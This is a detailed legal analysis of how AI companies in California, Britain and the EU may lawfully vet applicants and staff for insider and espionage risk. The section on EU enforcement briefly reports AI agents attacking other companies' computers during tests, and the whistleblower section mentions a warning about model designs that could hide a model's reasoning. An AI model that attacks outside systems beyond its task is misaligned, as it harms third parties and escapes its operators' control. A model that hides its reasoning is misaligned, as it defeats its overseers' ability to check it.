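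Only the federal government can use the Act's exemption for national defence. Agencies doing counter-espionage work may test the staff of Defense Department contractors, and the staff of other contractors who have access to top-secret information. A company with a Pentagon contract cannot give the tests itself. According to the eCFR, the government's general freedom to use lie detectors covers only its own employees. An agency that helped an AI company under the June 2026 memorandum therefore probably could not test engineers who work only on commercial models.

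Outside the security-guard and drug industries, a private company may request a polygraph test only while it investigates a specific loss, such as a theft of trade secrets. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the company must reasonably suspect that she was involved. Access alone is rarely enough for reasonable suspicion. The company must explain its suspicion to her in writing at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays.

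After finding the recorder in its conference room, OpenAI could not lawfully have asked everyone who used the room to take a lie detector test. It probably had enough suspicion to ask Abdulrahman Alfozan to take one after its camera, according to prosecutors, filmed him looking behind the television. Even then, under the regulations in the eCFR, OpenAI could not have dismissed him over the result without other evidence, and the examiner could not have asked about his politics or religion.

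California's own rule is looser in one respect. Under *Labor Code section 432.2* (Public.Law), an employer may not require a test but may request one if it first tells the person in writing about her rights. Federal law prohibits most such requests, but the state's written notice is still required for the few tests that federal law allows. Ignoring the notice requirement can be expensive. After thieves robbed a licensed marijuana grower in 2018, the company told its staff to take polygraph tests and dismissed Steven McDoniel when he failed. A jury awarded him $100,000, and Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025) reports that the state appeal court upheld the verdict.

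Given the polygraph's poor record in screening, the ban probably costs AI companies little beyond the occasional confession.

### Health and family history

Psychological conditions are one of the thirteen security clearance guidelines. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which covers employers with 15 or more staff, allows a company to ask a candidate before an offer whether she can do the job, but not whether she has a disability or has seen a psychiatrist. After a conditional offer, the company may ask about her health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, and it must keep the answers in a confidential medical file. It may withdraw the offer over a disability only if its reason is related to the job and necessary for the business.

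Asking current staff a health question is itself unlawful unless the question meets that test. California also applies the test to questions asked after a job offer, and its rules cover employers with as few as five staff.

Under these rules, SL4 companies would find it hard to fully follow RAND's suggestion that they copy the nuclear-weapons programme, which keeps assessing people's health. EEOC guidance accepts regular medical checks for police officers and firefighters, whose illness could put the public in immediate danger. The case is less clear for an engineer who can copy model weights, and the company would have to persuade a court that her job is comparable. The company has much more freedom to act on conduct. If she keeps leaving a secure laptop unlocked, it can suspend her access without asking for a diagnosis.

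Some personality tests count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the employer had chosen managers partly by their answers to about 500 questions from a questionnaire that psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. Some questions asked whether the person heard voices or saw things that others did not. The company said it wanted only to measure personality, but the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the test was medical because it would tend to exclude people with mental disorders. Before making an offer, an AI company could ask candidates whether they like working under strict rules, but it could not score them for paranoia.

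A test for illegal drugs is not a medical examination under the federal Act. But since 2024 California has barred most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, unless the job requires a federal background investigation or clearance. The clearance questionnaire that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI companies covers drug use, so a company in California would have to leave out questions about past cannabis use.

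A separate law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, forbids employers with 15 or more staff to request genetic information, which it defines to include illnesses in the family, even after a job offer. In 2013 Fabricut, a fabric distributor in Oklahoma, paid $50,000 to settle the EEOC's first lawsuit under the Act. The agency alleged that the company's medical examiner had asked a woman with a job offer about diseases in her family. California also bans genetic tests on applicants and staff, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

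This restricts what a company can ask in an insider check. A parent's illness can explain a sudden debt or months spent abroad, and a foreign intelligence service could exploit it by offering to pay for treatment. The company may ask an employee about the debt or the travel, but not whether anyone in her family is ill. The company does not break the law if she volunteers the reason.

### Debts and credit reports

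Section 1024.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from using credit reports except for certain jobs. Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) lists managerial and law-enforcement jobs among the exceptions. The exception most relevant to AI companies covers jobs with access to confidential information, including trade secrets. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Applicant and Employee Credit Report*, the information must be valuable because others do not know it, and the company must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

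Model weights and unpublished training methods easily meet that definition, so a company may check the credit of the engineers who handle them. The exception would not normally cover a receptionist. A company that gives every engineer access to a shared code repository could try to claim the exception for all of them, but a rejected candidate could argue that the company had made little effort to keep the contents secret.

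The California Employers Association (2025) advises that the employer must get written consent and give a separate notice that identifies the exception it relies on and the source of the report. The notice must also have a box the person can tick to receive a free copy of the report. The federal duties described earlier also apply, including providing a copy before any refusal.

Section 1024.5 covers only credit reports, so the company can apparently ask a candidate about her debts directly. But rejecting people for debt could exclude some ethnic groups more than others and lead to a disparate-impact claim. Federal law forbids private employers from firing someone solely because she has been bankrupt, but most appeals courts that have considered the question let them refuse to hire her for that reason.

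A credit report would have caught few of the known spies, since even most of those who stole for money were not in debt. It lists loans and late payments, mostly American ones, so it would not show a bribe paid into a foreign account. A report may be more useful for identifying people whose debts a spy recruiter could exploit, and a company could offer them a salary advance instead of rejecting them.

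### Private accounts and public posts

California employers may not ask applicants or staff for the passwords to their personal social media, make them open an account while the employer watches, or have them hand over its contents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980* defines social media broadly enough to include emails, text messages and photographs. An employer may not punish someone for refusing an unlawful request. The bill that created the rule, the California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012), exempts the state's Labor Commissioner from having to investigate violations, so a candidate may have to sue.

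According to CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, an exception lets an employer ask an employee for personal material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, but the employer may use the material only for that purpose. The employer may also demand passwords to devices it issued. The law firm Winston & Strawn argued in *California Social Media Law Likely Does Not Protect Background Checks* (2013) that the misconduct exception does not cover routine vetting.

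The legality of OpenAI's leak inquiry in September 2026 could depend on that exception. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked three safety researchers, whom OpenAI later dismissed, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Messages on a phone count as social media under section 980, but OpenAI was investigating a particular leak, so it could argue that their chats with that researcher were relevant. It would be harder to justify reading anything else on the phones. The exception also mentions only a request to divulge material, not a demand to unlock a device, so whether it covers unlocking a phone is open to argument.

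Section 980 does not stop a company from reading public posts. But Proskauer (2018) warns that a public profile may reveal an applicant's race, nationality, disability or possible pregnancy, none of which the company may hold against her. The company can reduce this risk by having someone who is not involved in the hiring decision read the posts and pass on only relevant facts, such as an undeclared job at a foreign company. If it pays an outside firm to read them, the rules on background reports apply.

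### Political views and private conduct

Federal discrimination law does not protect political opinions at private companies, but California gives them considerable protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities, or to threaten to fire employees to make them take up or drop a political cause. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state supreme court held that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a candidate, and indicated that applicants have the same protection.

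An AI company that rejected everyone who had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development would therefore take a serious legal risk. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had signed such a letter. Campaigning for a law to ban superintelligence is plainly political, but a technical opinion is harder to classify. If a candidate says in an interview that advanced AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a court might treat that as a forecast and not as political activity, unless she also campaigned on it.

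Views on AI risk would in any case be a poor way to identify likely leakers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development in September 2026, so supporting a slowdown hardly distinguishes a future leaker from company leadership.

An AI company can judge whether a candidate will do the work, so it may ask whether she would help train a more powerful model and reject her if she refuses. It may also ask whether she has ever broken a confidentiality agreement. Suppose it asks every candidate what she would do if managers released a model that she believed could kill thousands of people. One candidate says she would tell the state attorney general, and another says she would send the unpublished model designs to a newspaper. California protects employees who report to the attorney general, but it is less clear whether that protection extends to applicants. The company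 can reject the second candidate because she has described a breach of contract.

California protects employees' private lives less than their politics. Security clearance reviews consider sexual behaviour, but a Californian employer may not discriminate over sexual orientation or marital status, and the state constitution's right to privacy binds private companies. The Labor Code also mentions lawful conduct outside working hours, but state courts have held that this wording creates no new rights. An employer could probably act on an employee's undisclosed affair with a foreign diplomat if it had a rule requiring staff to report such contacts and applied it to everyone.

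### Staff who report dangers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite the case as evidence that the law gave AI staff little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worried researchers at the time were legal.

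Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It also bars employers from punishing employees for having made such a report in an earlier job.

SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, also lets some employees report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this applies to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI notes that it is not yet clear how many employees this covers. A narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team, while a broad one could include anyone who works on information security.

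According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, an employee with this protection only has to show in court that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for other reasons. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

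The law protects an employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or staff with power to fix the problem, but not one who goes to journalists or outside researchers. It doesn't protect contractors, even though AI companies often use them to test models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI considers too small to deter one with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

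The dismissals at OpenAI are a hard case under these rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people dismissed, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Those conversations are not on the list. He also says he warned a board member and a senior executive about model designs that could hide a model's reasoning. If he reasonably believed the designs posed a catastrophic danger, those warnings might count, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

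The law only partly protects employees who warn about weak security. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, so an employee can safely tell the state that her company does not do what it published. But letting too many people open the code repository might break no rule, and an employee who complained about it would then have no protection.

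A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would close much of that gap. It would cover reports of security failures that could let foreigners steal AI technology, and protect contractors and former staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor is Chuck Grassley, one of the two senators who asked AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employ. He tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

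A company's security team has to distinguish people who copy documents for the attorney general from people who copy them for a rival, though the two can look alike in its logs. The law may protect copying for the attorney general, and federal law also protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Someone who copies documents for a rival has no such defence.

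### Software that scores applicants and staff

Since October 2025, California regulations have made clear that an employer is responsible for discrimination by software that makes or assists its hiring decisions. The employer must also keep the related data for four years. A tool that flags applicants with foreign ties would fall under these regulations. If it flagged people of Chinese origin far more often than others, the stored data would help a rejected applicant show this.

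From 1 January 2027, regulations under the state's privacy act add duties for large companies whose software replaces human judgement in hiring, promotion or dismissal. The company must tell people beforehand how the system works, explain its output if they ask, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person. These duties do not apply if a trained reviewer considers the output along with other information and has the authority to overrule it. A company that systematically monitors its staff and uses software to infer from this how reliable they are must also write a risk assessment. For monitoring that began before 2026, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

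Two more laws, signed in September 2026, cover employees. Under SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, a company that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person confirm the result from the underlying records and tell the employee in writing. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an earlier bill, vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring.

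SB 947 is well suited to insider alerts because most of the people they flag are innocent. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. A program that counted opened messages would have missed that request. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. SB 947 also forbids companies from using software to predict which employees will exercise a legal right and then punishing them for it. That would cover a tool meant to spot future whistleblowers.

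The second law, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer how an individual employee feels. Some insider-risk products look for anger or despair in messages, because grievances precede many betrayals, and the law may prohibit this use. It has an exception for tools that ensure safety, but it is unclear whether protecting trade secrets counts as safety. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version describes an exception that did not cover tools that use AI to infer emotions. If the final wording has the same limit, a company's security team could not rely on the exception to use such tools.

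The table shows how these rules apply to an AI company in San Francisco with at least 15 staff, for jobs that involve no classified work.

| Tool | Before an offer | After a conditional offer | Current staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | No | No | Only on reasonable suspicion about a specific loss |
| Health questions and clinical psychological tests | No | Yes, if related to the job and put to everyone entering it | Only if related to the job and necessary for the business |
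| Family medical history and genetic tests | No | No | No, apart from narrow exceptions such as paperwork for family leave |
| Credit report | Only for listed jobs, including those with access to trade secrets | The same | The same |
| Private accounts and messages | No | No | Only material relevant to a misconduct investigation |
| Public posts | Yes, but not to learn protected facts | The same | The same |
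| Political activity | Not a lawful reason to refuse someone | The same | Not a lawful reason to dismiss someone |
| Software that flags or scores people | Yes, but the company is liable for bias; from 2027, notice and a right to opt out or appeal if it replaces human judgement | The same | The same; no inferring of emotions from January 2027, and a human check before dismissal from July 2027 |

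## Rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any information that an organisation records about a person, and Britain kept a near-identical version when it left the EU. Both laws apply whether an employer checks a candidate itself or hires an outside firm. In California, by contrast, a candidate's rights under ICRAA to notice and a copy of the report mostly cover checks by outside firms.

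An AI company hiring in London, Paris, Munich or Dublin needs a lawful reason for each check and may collect only the information it needs. It must tell candidates what it is collecting and, if they ask, must normally give them a copy within a month. It can withhold some information, such as details that would expose another person, but its security team has no general exemption.

### Nationality and national security in Britain

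The Equality Act 2010 forbids race discrimination at work and counts nationality as part of race, along with colour and ethnic or national origins. A British employer therefore can't refuse all foreigners, which Title VII allows in the United States, though it can turn away someone who has no permission to work. If it rejects someone directly because of her nationality, it needs one of the Act's exceptions, because a good business reason is no defence.

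The most important exception here is section 192 of the *Equality Act 2010*, under which a person does not break the Act by doing "anything it is proportionate to do" to safeguard national security. The official note gives the example of denying people of a particular nationality access to sensitive information to guard against terrorist attacks. Unlike Title VII's security exception, section 192 does not require a government programme, so an AI company could argue, without official backing, that keeping model weights from a hostile state protects national security.

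A private employer relied on section 192 and lost in the Employment Tribunals case *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024). Babcock, a defence company, had taken on a mechanical engineer with British and Turkish citizenship, through an agency, to work on weapon-launching systems for Britain's next nuclear submarines. He started on 8 August 2022. Three days later Babcock ended the arrangement because of his second nationality, which a manager believed the contract did not allow.

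The tribunal accepted that the manager had acted to safeguard national security, because that part of the test depends on what the decision-maker believed. Proportionality is judged objectively, and Babcock failed that part. Its contract barred anyone who was "not a UK National", but Narli was a UK national. Babcock could also have asked its customer what the clause meant or requested permission to keep him, and either would probably have taken two to three weeks. Babcock offered no evidence that dual nationals were a greater risk than other British citizens, and the tribunal pointed out that a man who gave up Russian citizenship just before he started would have passed Babcock's rule.

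Narli's compensation was likely to be reduced because the tribunal found a 40% chance that he would have lost the work two weeks later anyway, as he did not yet have a security clearance. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, but an AI company that wrote its own nationality rule would have a weaker case than Babcock, which was relying on a government contract, though it had misread it.

Binary AI, a small British company, won a discrimination case in 2025 that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The company looks for hidden flaws in software that Western governments use, and had a contract with a Ministry of Defence agency. It turned down Tianlin Xu, a Chinese scientist, for a research job paying up to £220,000. The director told her by email that he had decided "on the sole basis of your nationality", after defence officials had advised him against hiring a Chinese national (McCulloch,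 2025, *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal*).

In *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd* (2025), an Employment Tribunal rejected Ms Xu's claims of direct and indirect race discrimination. The judge found that she lost the job because a better candidate had accepted it. McCulloch presents the case as a ruling that companies may refuse Chinese nationals for sensitive work, but the finding does not go that far. Binary's director had written that the company was too small to build the separation and security controls it would need to hire someone of her nationality. A company that already divides its secrets into compartments could hardly make that argument, and a tribunal would probably ask why limits on a candidate's access were not enough.

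Government employers, unlike companies, can defend a decision with intelligence the claimant never sees. Tariq, a Home Office employee, challenged this use of secret evidence in a discrimination claim. Judgments published by The National Archives record that he lost in the Employment Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2011. In *Mr V Patel v Home Office*, the department had withdrawn a job offer because it thought the number of relatives Patel had in India created a security risk. It relied on section 192 and accepted that, much as in ordinary indirect discrimination cases, it had to show a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of achieving it. A company that rejected someone over relatives abroad would have to meet the same test without secret evidence.

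Export law gives a London employer fewer reasons than an American one to sort staff by nationality, because Britain and the EU have no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. But American export rules still apply to American technology abroad. If a US company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its London office, US law can treat that as an export to China. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign persons everywhere, including British staff in London.

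### Criminal records and clearances in Britain

For most jobs in England and Wales, an employer may obtain only a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service, the government's criminal-records agency. It lists convictions that are not yet "spent", meaning the law still allows most employers to take them into account. More detailed certificates are available only for listed kinds of work, such as caring for children, and training AI models is not on the list. It is a crime for an employer to make a candidate request their own police file and hand it over.

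Under rules in force since October 2023, a conviction becomes spent one year after the end of a prison sentence of up to a year, and four years after the end of a sentence of between one and four years. If an English court had given six months in 2022 to the San Francisco finalist who broke into a former employer's computers, her conviction would have been spent by the middle of 2024. In March 2027 her basic certificate would be blank, she could lawfully say that she had no convictions, and an English employer could not properly refuse her over the conviction. The Californian company could probably defend refusing her. If her sentence had been two years, an English employer could have seen the conviction until 2028.

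Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes verification from vetting in its Employment Practices Code of 2011. Verification means checking a candidate's claims, such as her degree. Vetting means asking other people about her, and the Code advises it only where there are particular and significant risks and no less intrusive alternative. It advises employers to vet as late as possible, look for specific information rather than general intelligence, and let the candidate respond to anything that may lead to her rejection. The Code predates the GDPR, but its advice fits the newer law. An AI company could far more easily justify vetting an engineer who will handle model weights than vetting a recruiter.

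Government vetting has several levels. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard covers identity, the right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions, and any company can copy it. Above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the person's private life. A company can't get these for its staff unless a government body or an approved contractor sponsors the post. SC also covers spent convictions and the person's finances. Babcock's security director told the tribunal that SC took one to two months.

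British clearances depend less on citizenship than American ones. Apart from some reserved posts, applicants mainly need to have lived in the country long enough for officials to check them, usually five years for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting. A permanent resident like Linwei Ding would not be ruled out automatically, although defence officials told Binary's director that a Chinese national could not work in his field. People who lose a clearance can appeal to an independent panel, but may never learn the full reasons. *Home Office v Mohammed Shah* (2025), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, involved an immigration officer who lost his job after the department withdrew his clearance.

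NPSA, the UK government's protective security authority, advises private employers to assess the risk of each role, match the checks to it, and continue them after hiring. This is close to RAND's approach. NPSA's advice has no legal force and would not excuse discrimination, but an employer that followed it would find it easier to show that a check was proportionate.

### What EU data law leaves to each country

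Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may record criminal convictions only if EU or national law authorises it, so the rules differ between countries. Irish law allows it with the person's explicit consent, among other grounds. French law limits employers to questions with a direct and necessary link to the job. A French employer with a good reason may ask to see the shortest form of a candidate's criminal record, but the data regulator advises employers to note only that they checked the record and not to keep a copy.

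Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions, religion and ethnic origin. A question about family abroad may fall under the article even though nationality is not on its list. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could infer sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, the names and birthplaces of a candidate's parents could reveal her ethnic origin.

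American background checks rely on the candidate's signed permission. Permission carries much less weight in Europe, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that someone who needs a job can freely refuse. A company usually has to rely instead on its legitimate interest in security, which it must weigh against the candidate's privacy. An excessive check is unlawful even if the candidate agrees to it.

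EU law bans discrimination based on ethnic origin in every member state but does not generally ban discrimination based on nationality. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that country of birth alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin. Citizens of other EU states have separate protection, so a company in Munich cannot prefer a German to an Italian because of nationality. A Chinese engineer depends more on national law, which forbids nationality discrimination in Ireland and France.

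### Germany and its works councils

Article 88 of the GDPR lets each EU country make more specific rules for employment. Germany's main provision, section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act, allows an employer to handle personal data when necessary to decide whether to hire someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that national rules which merely repeat the GDPR do not meet Article 88. The ruling concerned a nearly identical provision in the state of Hesse, so section 26 is now in doubt. Careful employers therefore also rely on the GDPR directly.

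German labour courts have long limited what employers may ask in job interviews. An employer may ask only about matters in which it has a legitimate interest connected with the job. A bank, for example, may ask a prospective cashier about theft convictions but not about drink-driving. A candidate may lie in answer to an improper question, and the employer can't later cancel the contract because of the lie. In 2012 the Federal Labour Court held that employers generally may not ask about criminal investigations that prosecutors have closed.

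A German employer usually sees a candidate's criminal record only if the candidate applies for a certificate of conduct and hands it over. The certificate normally leaves out a first conviction if the punishment was at most three months in prison or a fine of 90 days' income. A small theft would therefore not appear, but a serious conviction for stealing company data would appear for some years.

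Many German workplaces also have a works council, made up of elected staff representatives. An employer needs the council's consent to use a staff questionnaire, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the council must also approve each hire, though it can refuse only on listed grounds. It has a say in introducing software that can monitor staff, including the insider-risk tools that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A works council could delay a questionnaire like the Private SF-86 in the SL5 Standard for months, and would probably get its questions about drug use and relatives removed.

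These powers do not cover senior executives, whom AI companies seem to check least, so the works council would not be an obstacle to checking them. New offices often have no council because employees have to organise an election first.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU seems to require checks that its privacy law restricts. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models adequately against theft. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET explains, but a company that does not sign it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

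The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company that signs it to name the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. An appendix lists "background checks on employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control access to them. The company must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, limit how many people can reach the weights directly, and review at least every six months who may do so. It checks that its defences against insiders work through "periodic personnel integrity testing".

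The appendix does not specify what a background check should cover, and its list does not mention nationality or foreign ties. It covers fewer people than RAND's SL3, which calls for a background check on every employee. It excludes researchers who know valuable training methods but cannot access the weights, and anyone working on a model weaker than one whose weights the public can already download.

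A company can avoid a conflict with privacy law in two ways. It can choose a lawful check, such as confirming a German candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, which is a background check on any ordinary reading. Or it can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and justify the change in its report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The objective here is to stop insiders who take a job to get access to the weights. Requiring two people to approve copying the weights would be a reasonable substitute, because it works against an impostor whom nobody detected at hiring.

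The Code does not override other law. Its introduction describes it as part of, and complemented by, other EU laws. As a voluntary code, it is not the legal authorisation that Article 10 of the GDPR requires for criminal records. The penalties also discourage excessive checks, because fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, compared with 3% for breaking the AI Act's rules on these models.

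The Code applies to developers who sell in the EU, wherever their staff work. A signatory with engineers in San Francisco and London therefore has to check them all, while following Californian and British rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter expected these duties to fall on only about 5 to 15 developers.

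### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies received one. Many of the requests concerned copyright. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic.

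The security questions covered "physical, human and AI-related risks", according to Mondaq's summary. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wanted evidence of how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. Theft by an employee is a human risk, but the Commission has not said publicly whether it asked about background checks.

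Officials have spoken more forcefully about AI agents that attacked other companies' computers during tests. Asked about those incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company with a weak vetting programme is unlikely to face such measures soon. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the AI Office describes technical talks with companies as its first choice.

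Regulators may learn more about vetting from staff than from formal requests. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced a secure tool through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations. An employee in Dublin could use it to report that her company had never checked the contractors with access to its model weights.

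### One question in three places

Suppose the company wants to ask every candidate about foreign contacts if the job gives access to model weights. The table is for a job that involves no classified work.

| | California | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a foreign state has paid her | Yes, if it asks everyone applying for the job | Yes, if it can show why the job requires it | Probably yes, with the works council's consent to the form |
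| Ask about relatives abroad | Lawful if relevant to the job, but useful evidence for her if she is rejected | Only if necessary for the job, with extra safeguards if the answer reveals ethnic origin | Doubtful as a routine question, and she may lie if it is improper |
| Secretly pay a firm to look for foreign ties | No, in routine hiring | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify |
| Let her see the findings | Yes for an outside firm's report; ICRAA gives her little from the company's own staff | Yes, on request, whoever did the check, with some exceptions | The same as in England |
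| Reject her over relatives abroad | Risky if it excludes one group more than others and the company can't show a need | Only if proportionate, with section 192 as a possible defence | Risky if it excludes one ethnic group more than others without good reason |

Compensation for discrimination also differs. English tribunals can award an unlimited amount. German law caps the award for distress at three months' pay if the candidate would not have got the job anyway, and candidates normally have only two months to make a claim.

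A company that wanted one form for all its offices would have to follow the rules that apply in Munich. It could keep the questions about the candidate's own dealings with foreign states but would have to drop the general question about relatives. It would lose little by doing so, because having family abroad is weak evidence that someone is a spy.
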